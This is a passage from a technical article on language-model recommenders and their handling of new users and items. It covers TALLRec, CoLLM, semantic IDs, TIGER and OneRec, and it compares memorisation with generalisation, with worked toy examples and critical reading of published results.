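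For films, these two studies give only a wide range for the amount of data at which conventional models overtake TALLRec. Conventional models were near chance with 256 examples. With 33,891, DIN was slightly ahead of TALLRec on AUC, SASRec was level and matrix factorisation was still behind. On books, DIN led by a wide margin, but matrix factorisation and SASRec trailed TALLRec even with more than 700,000 ratings. The amount of data needed to overtake TALLRec evidently depends on the conventional model. The researchers also removed every user and book with fewer than 20 interactions from the book data, which favoured the conventional models.

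Neither study measures the whole curve. The narrower crossovers described earlier, at 50 to 100 users for GPT-2 and about five past interactions in the review study, are for language models without recommendation training.

A shop may reach the crossover for some items before others. Zhang, Feng and colleagues split their test by whether the user and item had appeared at least three times in training. When they had, matrix factorisation beat TALLRec on overall AUC, though not on AUC calculated within each user. Otherwise, TALLRec was clearly better. An established shop may therefore do best with a conventional model for its older products and a language model for its newest ones.

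### Feeding learned vectors to the language model

CoLLM tries to get both advantages from one model. Two books with similar descriptions may have quite different readers, and a model that has only the text can't tell them apart. CoLLM therefore takes the vectors p_u and q_i that matrix factorisation, or another conventional model, has learned for the user and the item. A small network g converts each into a vector of the kind the language model uses for a token:

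user token = g(p_u)  item token = g(q_i)

The prompt contains the titles the user liked, followed by the user token, and a question about whether the user would enjoy a given title, followed by the item token. The answer is "Yes" or "No", as in TALLRec.

Training has two steps. The first fine-tunes the language model with a low-rank adapter on text-only prompts. The second freezes the language model and trains g, and optionally the conventional model as well. Zhang, Feng and colleagues separate the steps because a model trained with the vectors from the start might learn to depend on them and recommend badly when the vectors carry little information.

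On books, CoLLM raised AUC from TALLRec's 0.738 to 0.811 by adding vectors from matrix factorisation. Averaging the scores of matrix factorisation and TALLRec gave 0.778, so the language model does somewhat better by using the two sources together. But DIN alone reached 0.816, and combining it with the language model added only 0.009. The gain in AUC within users was larger, from 0.615 to 0.647. Most of CoLLM's advantage over TALLRec on books therefore comes from the conventional model, and a shop that already runs DIN would have to decide whether the remaining gain justifies running a seven-billion-parameter model for every candidate.

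An item without interactions doesn't benefit from this. The toy shop's marble run, for example, has only an arbitrary starting vector, which g converts into an equally arbitrary token. Leaving the token out is safer, but then the model has only the text. BinLLM has the same limitation. It writes the vector as a string of binary digits that the language model can process as ordinary text, but the marble run's digits would be as meaningless as its vector.

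In the published cold-start results, CoLLM did slightly better than TALLRec on overall AUC and slightly worse on AUC within users. These results don't isolate items with no training interactions, because the "cold" items included some with one or two, which give an item at least a crude vector.

A-LLMRec deals with the problem by also learning to estimate an item's place from its text. Anwaar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-guided Collaborative Filtering with Language Models for Explainable Recommendation*, spell out this kind of design for their own system, RGCF-XRec. One small network, f, transforms the item's learned vector q_i, and another, h, transforms a text embedding t_i of its title and description. Training brings the two results together by reducing the average over items of

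‖f(q_i) − h(t_i)‖²

The two networks could make this zero by mapping every item to the same vector. To prevent that, training also requires a decoder to recover the original vectors from the transformed ones. For a new item, the system uses h(t_i) in place of the missing f(q_i).

This gives the marble run a sensible position, probably near the jigsaw if their descriptions are alike. But the position can't reflect anything the description doesn't predict, so if the marble run sells mainly to people who buy kites, only sales can show it. In Anwaar and colleagues' test on beauty products, A-LLMRec placed the right item in the top five 89% of the time for the most popular 35% of items and 63% of the time for the least popular 35%. The least popular products still had some interactions, so the figure for entirely new ones could be lower.

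### Training on one domain and recommending in another

A shop with no interactions to train on can use a recommender trained on data from another shop's customers. The user's history and the candidate items both come from the new domain, and only the training data come from elsewhere. In the training-free tests between music, films and books, by contrast, the user's history came from the other domain.

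SASRec can't be transferred in this way because it learns a separate vector for each item. Early transferable recommenders therefore represented items by their text. UniSRec trained on text embeddings from several domains, while Recformer processed the user's whole history as text, listing attributes such as title and brand for each item. The early results were modest. In the 2023 comparison by Hou and colleagues, UniSRec without training on the dataset did only slightly better than chance on films, and well below GPT-3.5.

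Anwaar and colleagues trained several recommenders on Amazon's sports products and tested them on toys and beauty products. SASRec placed the right item in the top five 7.1% of the time on toys, compared with 38.5% when they trained it on toys. UniSRec reached 10.8% on toys but did no better than SASRec on beauty products (6.3% against 6.7%). RGCF-XRec was the most accurate in both domains, with a hit rate 23.2% higher than A-LLMRec's on toys and 18.5% higher on beauty products.

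That last gain deserves little weight. RGCF-XRec adds written reasons why a customer would or wouldn't buy an item. In single-domain tests on sports products and toys, removing the reasons gave the same scores, to four decimal places, as the paper reports for A-LLMRec. The whole advantage there comes from the reasons, and the formula for generating them takes the correct answer as an input. If the researchers generated reasons for the test users in the same way, the prompts leaked the answer. They also kept only reasons that scored well on a quality measure, which is partly based on whether the reason supports the correct answer.

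The domains are also very similar. All three are sections of one shop, with the same style of title and description and the same way of recording purchases. Some customers probably appear in more than one section. A model that learned from sports buyers that people often stay with a brand or buy accessories for their last purchase could apply this to toys. These patterns might be much less useful for news, where an article is stale within a day. TALLRec's transfer from MovieLens to BookCrossing was a harder test in this respect because it crossed between services.

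The most ambitious industrial claim comes from LinkedIn, whose researchers presented 360Brew, a pre-production model with 150 billion parameters, as a single replacement for many separate ranking models. It receives members' profiles and behaviour as text, and the researchers say it can handle new parts of the site and unfamiliar ranking tasks from a prompt alone. This is also transfer between closely related domains, because a new LinkedIn feature has the same members and much the same profile data as the old ones.

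Later reports from LinkedIn are less encouraging for that design. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ranker, without calling it 360Brew. The ranker was a language model fine-tuned to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions such as whether a member would click on a post, much as in TALLRec. It looked promising on past data but never beat the existing system with real members. The model made poor use of numbers written as text, such as a post's like count, and a single member's history ran to tens of thousands of tokens. It ranked posts from outside a member's network well but did worse on posts from the member's own connections, because the strength of a working relationship is hard to put into a prompt.

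LinkedIn instead deployed a sequential model that uses two tokens per past post. Time spent on the feed rose by 2.1% overall but did not change significantly for new members. The model still uses a vector from a small language model that summarises each member's profile. Adding this vector raised AUC by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten past actions.

Fine-tuning a language model did help newcomers at an earlier step, retrieving posts for the ranking model to order. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 as an embedding model on members' reactions to posts. The model selects 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts by people outside the member's network. In a live test, engagement rose, with significant gains among newer members, who often have few connections to fill their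 feed.

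## Why do generative recommenders miss items that were not in their training data?

TALLRec and CoLLM evaluate items one at a time, so a service needs another system to choose which items they evaluate. A generative recommender doesn't need that system because it is trained to generate the identifier of the user's next item, token by token, and the item it identifies is the recommendation. These models work fairly well for new users but rarely recommend new items.

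Each training example makes the model more likely to generate the identifier of an item in some user's history. New items appear in none of these histories, so training doesn't directly raise the probability of their identifiers. The model's chance of generating a new item's identifier therefore depends on the tokens it shares with the identifiers of known items.

### Three kinds of identifier

| Identifier | Possible identifier for the marble run | What it shares with known items |
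|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number | 4817 | Digits, which have nothing to do with the toy |
| Title | Wooden marble run, 60 pieces | Words that the model met in pretraining |
| Semantic ID | (1, 3) | Codes that stand for similar descriptions |

Titles make the best use of a language model's pretraining, but they are long, and many begin with the same words. Semantic IDs are short and unique. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced them to generative recommendation with a model called TIGER. On Amazon toys that were in the training data, TIGER's Recall@10 was 0.0712 with semantic IDs and 0.0448 with random codes of similar length. The gap was wider on sports products, at 0.0400 against 0.0116.

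### Building a semantic ID

A text embedding model first turns the item's description into a vector. Residual quantisation then approximates this vector in steps. Each step has a codebook, which is a numbered list of vectors. The procedure picks the nearest vector in the codebook, writes down its number, subtracts it, and passes on what is left (the residual) to the next step:

c_d = the number of the codebook vector e nearest to r_d
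r_{d+1} = r_d − e

Suppose the toy shop's descriptions give the two-entry vectors below, which are unrelated to the vectors that matrix factorisation learned from ratings. In the first codebook, code 1 is (4, 1) and code 2 is (1, 4). In the second, code 1 is (1, 0), code 2 is (−1, 0) and code 3 is (0, 1).

| Toy | Description vector | First code | Residual | Second code | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
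| Chess set | (5, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Jigsaw | (3, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (1, 2) |
| Water pistol | (0, 4) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Kite | (1, 5) | 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | (2, 3) |
| Marble run (new) | (4.2, 1.9) | 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | 3 | (1, 3) |

The first code separates indoor toys from outdoor ones, and the second makes finer distinctions. The marble run gets a sensible ID even though it has no sales, because the procedure needs only its description.

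TIGER learns three codebooks of 256 vectors each, together with two networks. The first is a small network that compresses the embedding of an item's description from 768 entries to 32, and the second is trained to rebuild the original embedding from the codes. When several items get the same three codes, a fourth token distinguishes them. In Amazon's beauty section, one value of the first code covered most of the hair products, and another covered mainly make-up and skin products.

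### What a prefix tree does

Four tokens with 256 values each allow about 4.3 billion codes, but the Amazon datasets have only 10,000 to 20,000 items each. Even so, only 0.1% to 1.6% of the codes in TIGER's top ten belonged to no item. Constrained decoding prevents these invalid codes by using a prefix tree of valid codes, like the tree of titles described earlier. In the toy shop, the first token can be 1 or 2. The next token can be 1, 2 or 3 after 1, and 2 or 3 after 2.

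Adding the marble run to the tree makes its code legal but not likely. In the training data, the token after 1 was always 1 (the chess set) or 2 (the jigsaw). Suppose the model gives these probabilities for a customer who likes indoor toys:

| Toy | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess set | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.385 |
| Jigsaw | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.308 |
| Water pistol | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
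| Kite | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Marble run | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The marble run comes last, behind two outdoor toys, even though the model predicted its first token correctly. Both of its tokens occurred in training, but never in this order. Real systems use beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step and so usually discards an item like this before the list is complete.

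### New users and new items compared

The reproducibility study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put eight generative recommenders through the same whole-catalogue tests as SASRec. One user in ten was new, and an item counted as new if it never appeared in the training part of anyone's history. These are the Recall@10 scores on Amazon toys, with SASRec for comparison:

| Model | Identifier | Known users | New users | Known items | New items |
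|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | None; one vector per item | 0.0672 | 0.0418 | 0.0675 | 0.0012 |
| RID | Number | 0.0518 | 0.0239 | 0.0522 | 0.0000 |
| P5 | Number | 0.0430 | 0.0322 | 0.0431 | 0.0000 |
| TID | Title | 0.0414 | 0.0335 | 0.0416 | 0.0312 |
| GenRec | Title | 0.0253 | 0.0196 | 0.0251 | 0.0179 |
| TIGER | Semantic ID | 0.0654 | 0.0468 | 0.0652 | 0.0034 |
| LC-Rec | Semantic ID | 0.0753 | 0.0576 | 0.0756 | 0.0055 |
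| OneRec | Semantic ID | 0.0804 | 0.0602 | 0.0802 | 0.0043 |
| DiffGRM | Semantic ID | 0.0818 | 0.0595 | 0.0827 | 0.0022 |

A public reimplementation of OneRec, a system from the Chinese video service Kuaishou, lost a quarter of its recall on new users and 95% on new items. The loss on new users may have little to do with their absence from training, because they also had shorter histories than the known users, which gives any model less information. All four semantic-ID models beat SASRec on new buyers of toys.

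The other two datasets contain short videos and computer games:

| Model | Videos: known items | Videos: new users | Videos: new items | Games: known items | Games: new users | Games: new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0841 | 0.0506 | 0.0007 | 0.0769 | 0.0533 | 0.0015 |
| RID | 0.0511 | 0.0232 | 0.0000 | 0.0413 | 0.0256 | 0.0000 |
| P5 | 0.0490 | 0.0345 | 0.0000 | 0.0315 | 0.0250 | 0.0000 |
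| TID | 0.0467 | 0.0372 | 0.0121 | 0.0476 | 0.0362 | 0.0214 |
| GenRec | 0.0349 | 0.0256 | 0.0102 | 0.0295 | 0.0247 | 0.0196 |
| TIGER | 0.0716 | 0.0554 | 0.0043 | 0.0723 | 0.0527 | 0.0038 |
| LC-Rec | 0.0823 | 0.0603 | 0.0076 | 0.0815 | 0.0604 | 0.0079 |
| OneRec | 0.0844 | 0.0629 | 0.0078 | 0.0834 | 0.0609 | 0.0069 |
| DiffGRM | 0.0836 | 0.0614 | 0.0032 | 0.0801 | 0.0583 | 0.0027 |

The pattern holds on all three datasets. Models that write numbers never found a new item, and models that write titles found the most. Semantic IDs did best for new users and known items, but did poorly on new items, though better than guessing. OneRec scored 0.0078 on new videos, about 15 times what a random ranking would score.

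Titles help less with games and videos than with toys. TID's recall fell by 25% on new toys, 55% on new games and 74% on new videos. Its low scores on known items also greatly reduce its overall performance. If scores on new and known items stayed the same whatever the mix, TID would beat OneRec overall only once new items made up 59% of purchases for toys, 71% for games and 90% for videos. A news site might reach such shares, but few shops would.

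Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also ran TIGER with each kind of identifier and kept the rest of the model the same. Titles again did best on new items and worse elsewhere, so the pattern isn't due to other differences between the models that use titles and those that don't.

### How much can 48 toys show?

The average toy in the data has about 12 interactions. If the 48 new toys also averaged 12, and half of those interactions were test cases, the new-item test had about 300 cases. OneRec's score of 0.0043 would then correspond to one correct recommendation or slightly more, and TID's 0.0312 to about nine. The difference between titles and semantic IDs is probably real despite the small sample, especially since the larger datasets show it too. The ranking of the semantic-ID models on new toys is uninformative with so few correct recommendations.

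DiffGRM fills in all the tokens of a code in parallel instead of from left to right. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' results, it has the lowest new-item score of the four semantic-ID models on all three datasets, and less than half of LC-Rec's on each. Despite these scores, they write that DiffGRM "remains competitive" on new items and suggest that weaker dependence between tokens may make a model more robust. It is among the best models for known items and new users, which may explain the praise.

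### Bigger models, reinforcement learning and smaller codebooks

The researchers built TIGER on four sizes of Flan-T5, a family of pretrained language models from Google. Recall rose steadily with size in every test, but the largest version still did far worse on new items than on known ones. One likely reason is that semantic-ID tokens are new symbols to a language model. Whatever it learned about marble runs in pretraining is tied to the words, so it has to learn from interactions what code 3 after code 1 means.

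After ordinary training, OneRec's developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for recommendations that match users' choices. On toys, this step changed OneRec's recall on new items from 0.0045 to 0.0043, and TIGER's from 0.0034 to 0.0031. The researchers report these as falls of 4.4% and 8.8% and suggest that rewards based on known items reinforce familiar patterns. Their explanation may be right, but with about 300 test cases, the changes amount to less than a tenth of one correct recommendation. Results for new users also hardly moved (0.0605 to 0.0602 for OneRec, 0.0468 to 0.0459 for TIGER). There is no sign that the added step helps, but the differences are too small to be good evidence that it does harm.

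The codebook test has the same weakness. Cutting TIGER's codebooks from 256 vectors to 32 doubled its recall on new toys, from 0.0034 to 0.0068, but that may be a rise from one correct recommendation to two. Its recall on known toys fell from 0.0652 to 0.0601, which is more believable because it rests on thousands of cases. Smaller codebooks could still plausibly help with new items, since each code covers more items and a new item is more likely to share a longer part of its ID with known ones.

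### Where decoding goes wrong

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the model got each token of a semantic ID right, and how many tokens the prefix tree allowed at each position:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, known items | 0.1008 | 0.1794 | 0.8225 |
| Accuracy, new items | 0.0676 | 0.0372 | 0.0270 |
| Average number of legal tokens | 256 | 35.25 | 1.28 |

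The model predicts the first token nearly as easily for new items as for known ones, but the gap widens after that. Each token narrows the choices for the next, which helps with known items because often only one option is left by the third token. The researchers argue that the same narrowing hurts new items. Once the model enters a branch of the tree full of known items, it cannot get back to the new one.

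As an illustration, assume that each accuracy is conditional, meaning that it counts only cases where the earlier tokens were right. The chance of getting all three tokens right is then the product:

known items: 0.1008 × 0.1794 × 0.8225 ≈ 0.0149, or 1 in 67
new items: 0.0676 × 0.0372 × 0.0270 ≈ 0.00007, or 1 in 15,000

A gap of about 1.5 times at the first token would become one of more than 200 times for the whole ID.

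The assumption is doubtful, however. It fits the results for known items, since a blind guess among 1.28 options would be right about 78% of the time, close to the measured 82%, but it doesn't fit the 2.7% accuracy for new items well. If no other toy shares a new toy's first two tokens, only one third token is legal, and constrained decoding can't get it wrong. An accuracy of 2.7% would therefore require nearly every new toy to share its first two tokens with a known toy that the model rates higher. More probably, the figures for new items include cases where an earlier token was already wrong, in which case multiplying them counts the same mistakes several times. The true gap could be much smaller than 200 times, though the recall scores clearly show that it is large.

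### Is the prefix tree to blame?

If the tree were the main cause, removing it should help. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, tested this, among other things, with a one-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma. They set aside the newest 2% of items in three sections of Amazon and trained the model without any history that contained them. Then they tested it on customers whose next purchase was one of these items. This is the share of cases in which the top recommendation was right:

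| Decoding | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tree | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tree of new items only | 4.29% | 1.24% | 4.39% |
| Random choice among new items | 0.42% | 0.27% | 0.42% |

Without a tree, the model still never put the right new item first. With a tree that excluded every known item, it did so about ten times as often as chance on beauty products and toys. So the model had learned something about which new items suit which customers, but it had ranked other codes above them. Using a tree of only new items is not a fair test of a full recommender, because it reveals that the right item is new.

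Yang, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Generative and Dense Retrieval for Sequential Recommendation*, found the same crowding in TIGER's probabilities. TIGER gave the correct new item a lower probability than its tenth-ranked item, so beam search tended to drop the new item. TIGER's Recall@10 on new items was zero for beauty products, toys and computer games, and 0.002 for sports products.

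They also gave TIGER each past item's text embedding as an extra input, and it still failed on new items. A model that used the same information but scored every item by its text embedding found some of them, so the fault lies in the output step, where TIGER must generate an item's code exactly. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on semantic IDs, Google, Kuaishou and Meta have improved cold-start performance by using these codes as inputs to ranking models, which score items instead of generating their codes.

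Rajput and colleagues reported good results for new items in the original TIGER paper, but TIGER relied on a separate rule to recommend them. They removed 5% of the test items in Amazon's beauty section from training, and TIGER then beat a nearest-neighbour search on the item descriptions. TIGER did not have to write a new item's full code, because whenever it wrote the code of a known item, the rule added any new items with the same first three tokens, up to a fixed share of the list. Yang and colleagues object to having to choose this share, because a service may not know the right one.

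### Does the right neighbourhood suffice?

Peng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, tested how much a correct start helps the model. They trained TIGER on earlier interactions and tested it on later ones. This is closer to what a real service faces than the usual test, which hides each user's last item and so may train the model on purchases made after another user's test date.

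The Amazon results are of little use because the early periods contain so few users. The model had only three training histories for one test on sports products. The data from the cosmetics shop Sephora are better, with between 5,091 and 27,351 training histories. On the Sephora data, TIGER put at least one correct item in its top 20 for 34% of users when the correct items had appeared in the training data, and for none when they had not.

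The researchers then forced TIGER to begin with the correct tokens. In their data from the Chinese social network Weibo, the "items" are other users, and the model predicts whom someone will reply to or repost next. This is how often it completed the whole code correctly on posts about daily life:

| Tokens supplied | Known targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 0.003% |
| First | 47.3% | 0.05% |
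| First two | 75.1% | 1.5% |

Supplying the first two tokens makes the model about 500 times more likely to reach a new target, but it still misses more than 98% of the time. Wrong early tokens are therefore only part of the problem. However, Peng and colleagues seem to discard invalid codes after generation instead of blocking them with a tree. A tree would sometimes leave only one legal value for the last tokens, so supplying the first two might help more with one.

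A generative recommender may fail to generate a new item even when all of the item's tokens appeared in training. Every new Weibo target consisted entirely of such tokens, yet Recall@20 was only 0.0009. It was higher, at 0.014, for the 1% of new targets that shared their first three tokens with a known item.

Peng and colleagues also replaced TIGER's output step with one that scores every candidate. The share of users with a correct new item in the top 20 rose from 0.02% to 1.4% on sports products, and from zero to 2.9% on Weibo posts about technology. On the Weibo posts, the share for known items fell from 41% to 16%. These changes may not be due to the output step alone, because the scoring version also received an embedding of each candidate's description, which the original did not have when generating item codes.

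### Choosing from a list instead

A model that chooses among candidates in front of it doesn't have to produce a code it has never written. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Native Recommendation with Large Language Models*, built such a model, called DICE, on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. It processes the user's history together with each candidate's title and computes a score z for each. The probability of choosing candidate i is

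p_i = exp(z_i) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Training raises the probability of the item the user chose. The score depends only on text, so the model scores a new item the same way as a known one.

For the cold-start test, the researchers withheld about 20% of the items from training altogether. Each test case had ten of these new items and ten known ones as candidates, and the correct answer was always new. A random pick would be right 5% of the time:

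| Method | Books (Goodreads) | Musicians (LastFM) | Industrial products (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Fine-tuned to write titles | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.149 |
| The same, plus training on preferred and rejected items | 0.256 | 0.195 | 0.215 |
| DICE | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.250 |

All three language-model methods did far better than SASRec. DICE's own design doesn't explain the improvement, since both title-writing models beat DICE on books, though only by a tiny margin. The scores are consistent with a test of 121 cases, in which the title-writing models got 31 right and DICE got 29. The researchers ranked the candidates by the probability of their titles, so these models never had to find a new title among thousands of known ones.

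These figures also can't be compared with OneRec's because the list was so short. A new item here competed with ten known items, while a new toy in the full catalogue competed with 11,876. Even on a short list, new items were harder to get right. In the main test, which also used 20 candidates but withheld no items from training, DICE was right 53% of the time on books, 62% on musicians and 38% on industrial products.

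Liu and colleagues note that the withheld items may have appeared in the language model's pretraining data. This matters most for musicians, whom the prompt identifies only by name. A band's name reveals little about its music, so if a model picks the right new band four or five times as often as chance, its pretraining data almost certainly included text about that band. Industrial products have descriptive titles and few people write about them online, so matching the text probably explains more of the result. DICE also kept about two thirds of its accuracy on these products, compared with 45% on books and 37% on musicians. This is more encouraging for a shop with products nobody has reviewed yet, although DICE was still choosing from a list of 20 items it had been given.

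## Do trained models generalise or repeat sequences they have seen?

Most purchases are of items that appear in the training data. Often, though, the item never follows the customer's last purchase there, so a recommender has to generalise instead of repeating a known sequence. Many researchers believe that generative recommenders do this better than models such as SASRec. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking which test cases a model could answer by repeating a pair of items from training. Memorisation here means repeating the service's own training data, not recalling benchmark records from pretraining text.

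### Sorting test cases by the links they need

Their method looks at item transitions, which are ordered pairs of items in one user's history. Suppose a customer of an invented camping shop has bought a tent and then a stove, and next buys a lantern. The type of test case depends on what other customers did in the training data:

| Type of case | What the training histories contain |
|---|---|
| Memorisation | A stove, then directly a lantern |
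| Substitutability | A tent, then something else, then a lantern |
| Symmetry | A lantern, then directly a stove |
| Transitivity | A stove, then directly a water bottle; and a water bottle, then directly a lantern |
| Second-order symmetry | A rucksack, then directly a stove; and a rucksack, then directly a lantern |

Second-order symmetry also covers two similar patterns. In one, the same item follows both the stove and the lantern. In the other, a chain runs backwards, from the lantern to a rucksack and from that rucksack to the stove.

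If any training history has a stove directly followed by a lantern, the case counts only as memorisation. The other four types are all generalisation, and one case can belong to several. For these types, Ding and colleagues also check links from earlier purchases, up to four places before the target. A case with no link of any kind is uncategorised, which includes every case where the correct item was absent from training.

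The labels describe what the data would allow, not how a model reached its answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge in their replies to the referees of the conference version, *On the Memorization and Generalization of Generative Recommendation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026). They also acknowledge that the rules ignore how often a link occurs. One referee objected to the symmetry rule because buying A and then B can reflect different behaviour from buying B and then A. Their reply that order often matters little, as with *Iron Man* and *Captain America*, is reasonable for films but less so for a printer and its ink.

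### SASRec and TIGER on seven datasets

The researchers had SASRec and TIGER predict each user's last item from the whole catalogue. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| Dataset | Memorisation cases | SASRec on them | TIGER on them | SASRec, generalisation | TIGER, generalisation | SASRec, all | TIGER, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports products | 5.1% | 0.2816 | 0.1656 | 0.0128 | 0.0179 | 0.0253 | 0.0237 |
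| Beauty products | 8.6% | 0.3793 | 0.2456 | 0.0134 | 0.0210 | 0.0436 | 0.0383 |
| Scientific products | 4.0% | 0.2452 | 0.2348 | 0.0132 | 0.0177 | 0.0209 | 0.0243 |
| Musical instruments | 6.9% | 0.1973 | 0.2020 | 0.0173 | 0.0205 | 0.0291 | 0.0323 |
| Office products | 4.4% | 0.2405 | 0.2719 | 0.0097 | 0.0154 | 0.0190 | 0.0254 |
| Steam (computer games) | 37.4% | 0.3855 | 0.3885 | 0.0133 | 0.0157 | 0.1525 | 0.1551 |
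| Yelp (local businesses) | 4.2% | 0.2487 | 0.1402 | 0.0233 | 0.0213 | 0.0321 | 0.0257 |

TIGER generalised better than SASRec on every dataset except Yelp. The paper also concludes that SASRec is better at memorisation, but the evidence for this is weaker. SASRec memorised far better on sports products, beauty products and Yelp, but only slightly better on scientific products, and TIGER led on the other three datasets.

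Ding and colleagues repeated the test with two more models. LRURec is a recurrent model that, like SASRec, treats each item as a single unit. PSID generates semantic IDs and gives each item a unique one. Across the seven datasets, PSID was better than LRURec at generalisation on all but Yelp, and worse at memorisation on all but office products. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one pair of models, but none of the datasets has more than two million interactions.

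### Where the score comes from

Each type of case contributes its share of the tests multiplied by the model's average score on it. For sports products, this gives:

| Type of case | Share of tests | SASRec: share × score | TIGER: share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 5.1% | 0.051 × 0.2816 = 0.0144 | 0.051 × 0.1656 = 0.0084 |
| Generalisation | 84.7% | 0.847 × 0.0128 = 0.0108 | 0.847 × 0.0179 = 0.0152 |
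| Uncategorised | 10.2% | 0.102 × 0.0004 ≈ 0 | 0.102 × 0.0003 ≈ 0 |
| Total | 100% | 0.0252 | 0.0236 |

On sports products, memorisation cases are 5.1% of the tests but supply 57% of SASRec's score and 36% of TIGER's. This is why SASRec scores higher overall, although TIGER does better on the generalisation cases, which are 85% of the tests. On Steam, memorisation cases supply about 94% of each model's score, so the overall score there barely measures generalisation.

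Even the generalisation score comes mostly from easy cases. In substitutability cases, one of the customer's earlier purchases came before the correct item, but not directly before it, in someone's training history. These cases are 14.3% of the sports tests, but the published breakdown implies that they account for about two thirds of SASRec's generalisation total and 69% of TIGER's. Together with the memorisation cases, they make up about a fifth of the tests and account for 86% of SASRec's overall score and 80% of TIGER's.

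In the remaining 70% of the tests, a model would have to reverse or combine links. By the same arithmetic, SASRec averages 0.0051 on these tests and TIGER 0.0066. TIGER's score is equivalent to putting the right item first for one customer in 150 and missing it for all the others. That is about 27 times the score of a random ranking, but recommending popular items could account for part of the difference. TIGER generalises better than SASRec in these cases, but both models nearly always fail.

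### How far simple counting gets

If most of the score comes from pairs that occurred in training, a program that only counts pairs should do well. Petrov, Chandar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sequential Recommendation Benchmarks Really Require Higher-Order Sequence Modelling?*, tested two such programs, Sequential Rules and their own PCTM. For each past item b, PCTM estimates how likely item a is to come next:

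P(a | b) = (C_ba + τ/N) / (C_b + τ)

C_ba is the number of times a came after b in training, with nearer occurrences counting more. C_b is the total for all items that came after b, N is the number of items, and τ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled towards equal probability for all items. PCTM sums the logarithms of these estimates over the user's history, giving recent items more weight, and corrects for popularity. It cannot combine "stove, then water bottle" with "water bottle, then lantern".

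These are the NDCG@10 scores on the full catalogues. eSASRec is an improved version of SASRec:

| Method | Beauty | Sports | Toys | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0537 | 0.0315 | 0.0575 | 0.1662 | 0.1806 |
| eSASRec | 0.0524 | 0.0324 | 0.0533 | 0.1739 | 0.1969 |
| Sequential Rules | 0.0605 | 0.0371 | 0.0730 | 0.1505 | 0.1115 |
| PCTM | 0.0635 | 0.0368 | 0.0738 | 0.1815 | 0.1431 |

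PCTM beat both neural models on four of the five datasets. The neural models had a clear advantage only on MovieLens-20M, the larger set of film ratings. Petrov and colleagues suggest that counting gives the program reliable pair estimates that a neural model would have to learn from sparse data. They did not test TIGER under the same conditions. Their scores also aren't comparable with those of Ding and colleagues, because the two studies prepared the data and tested the models differently.

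A new model's higher score on the small Amazon datasets is therefore poor evidence that it has learned complex patterns in users' behaviour, because it may only have estimated the pairs better. Researchers who claim that a model has learned such patterns should include a pair-counting baseline, which takes little compute.

### How shared codes help and hurt

Ding and colleagues attribute TIGER's advantage in generalisation to the tokens that items share. Suppose the stove's semantic ID is (4, 7, 12) and the lantern's is (4, 9, 3). No training history has this stove followed by this lantern, but one has another stove, (4, 7, 30), followed by another lantern, (4, 9, 21). Because the two stoves share their first two tokens, as do the two lanterns, TIGER can learn that IDs starting with (4, 9) tend to follow IDs starting with (4, 7), and apply this to the new pair. SASRec gives the two stoves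 unrelated identifiers, so it can learn that they are alike only from who bought them.

The researchers call this prefix memorisation, because a new pair of items can begin with tokens that the model has already seen together in training. In one real case, a customer bought an argan oil hair treatment after a vitamin C serum. The pair was new, but 23 training pairs matched it on the first two tokens of each item, and most of these were other serums followed by other argan oils. TIGER ranked the hair treatment first, while SASRec did not include it in its top ten.

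Sharing tokens can also make a model miss a reliable pair of products. In one case, every time a particular emu oil product appeared in training, the same facial moisturiser followed it. SASRec ranked the moisturiser first, but TIGER left it out of its top ten. Products with the emu oil's first two tokens were usually followed by face masks, and only about 1% of the transitions from those products led to the moisturiser's prefix.

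It is less certain how much of TIGER's generalisation this explains. Ding and colleagues report that more than 99% of test cases match a training pair on the first token of each ID, but this would be likely even by chance, because there are only 65,536 (256 × 256) possible pairs of first tokens and the sports training data contain about 190,000 adjacent pairs of items. Longer matches are more informative and much rarer. With PSID on beauty products, 44% of transitivity cases matched on at least two tokens, and the rest matched only on the first. Better evidence is that TIGER's lead over SASRec grew with the number of matching training pairs and the length of the match.

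The researchers also varied the codebook size in a controlled experiment. For IDs of four tokens, cutting the codebooks from 1,024 vectors to 64 raised the share of cases matching on at least two tokens from 37% to 69%. Across four ID lengths, with the model size fixed and equal computation at each length, the smaller codebooks improved generalisation by 10.24% on average and reduced memorisation by 7.62%. This experiment is the strongest support for their explanation because only the codes changed.

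Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the service. If these average changes applied to TIGER's results above, its overall score would rise by about 4% on sports products and fall by about 6.5% on Steam, where far more of the cases are memorisation. *The Best of the Two Worlds* (2025) reports that larger codebooks improved overall accuracy because fewer items shared a code. It still uses codebooks of 128 vectors instead of 256 because so much of the larger ones went unused.

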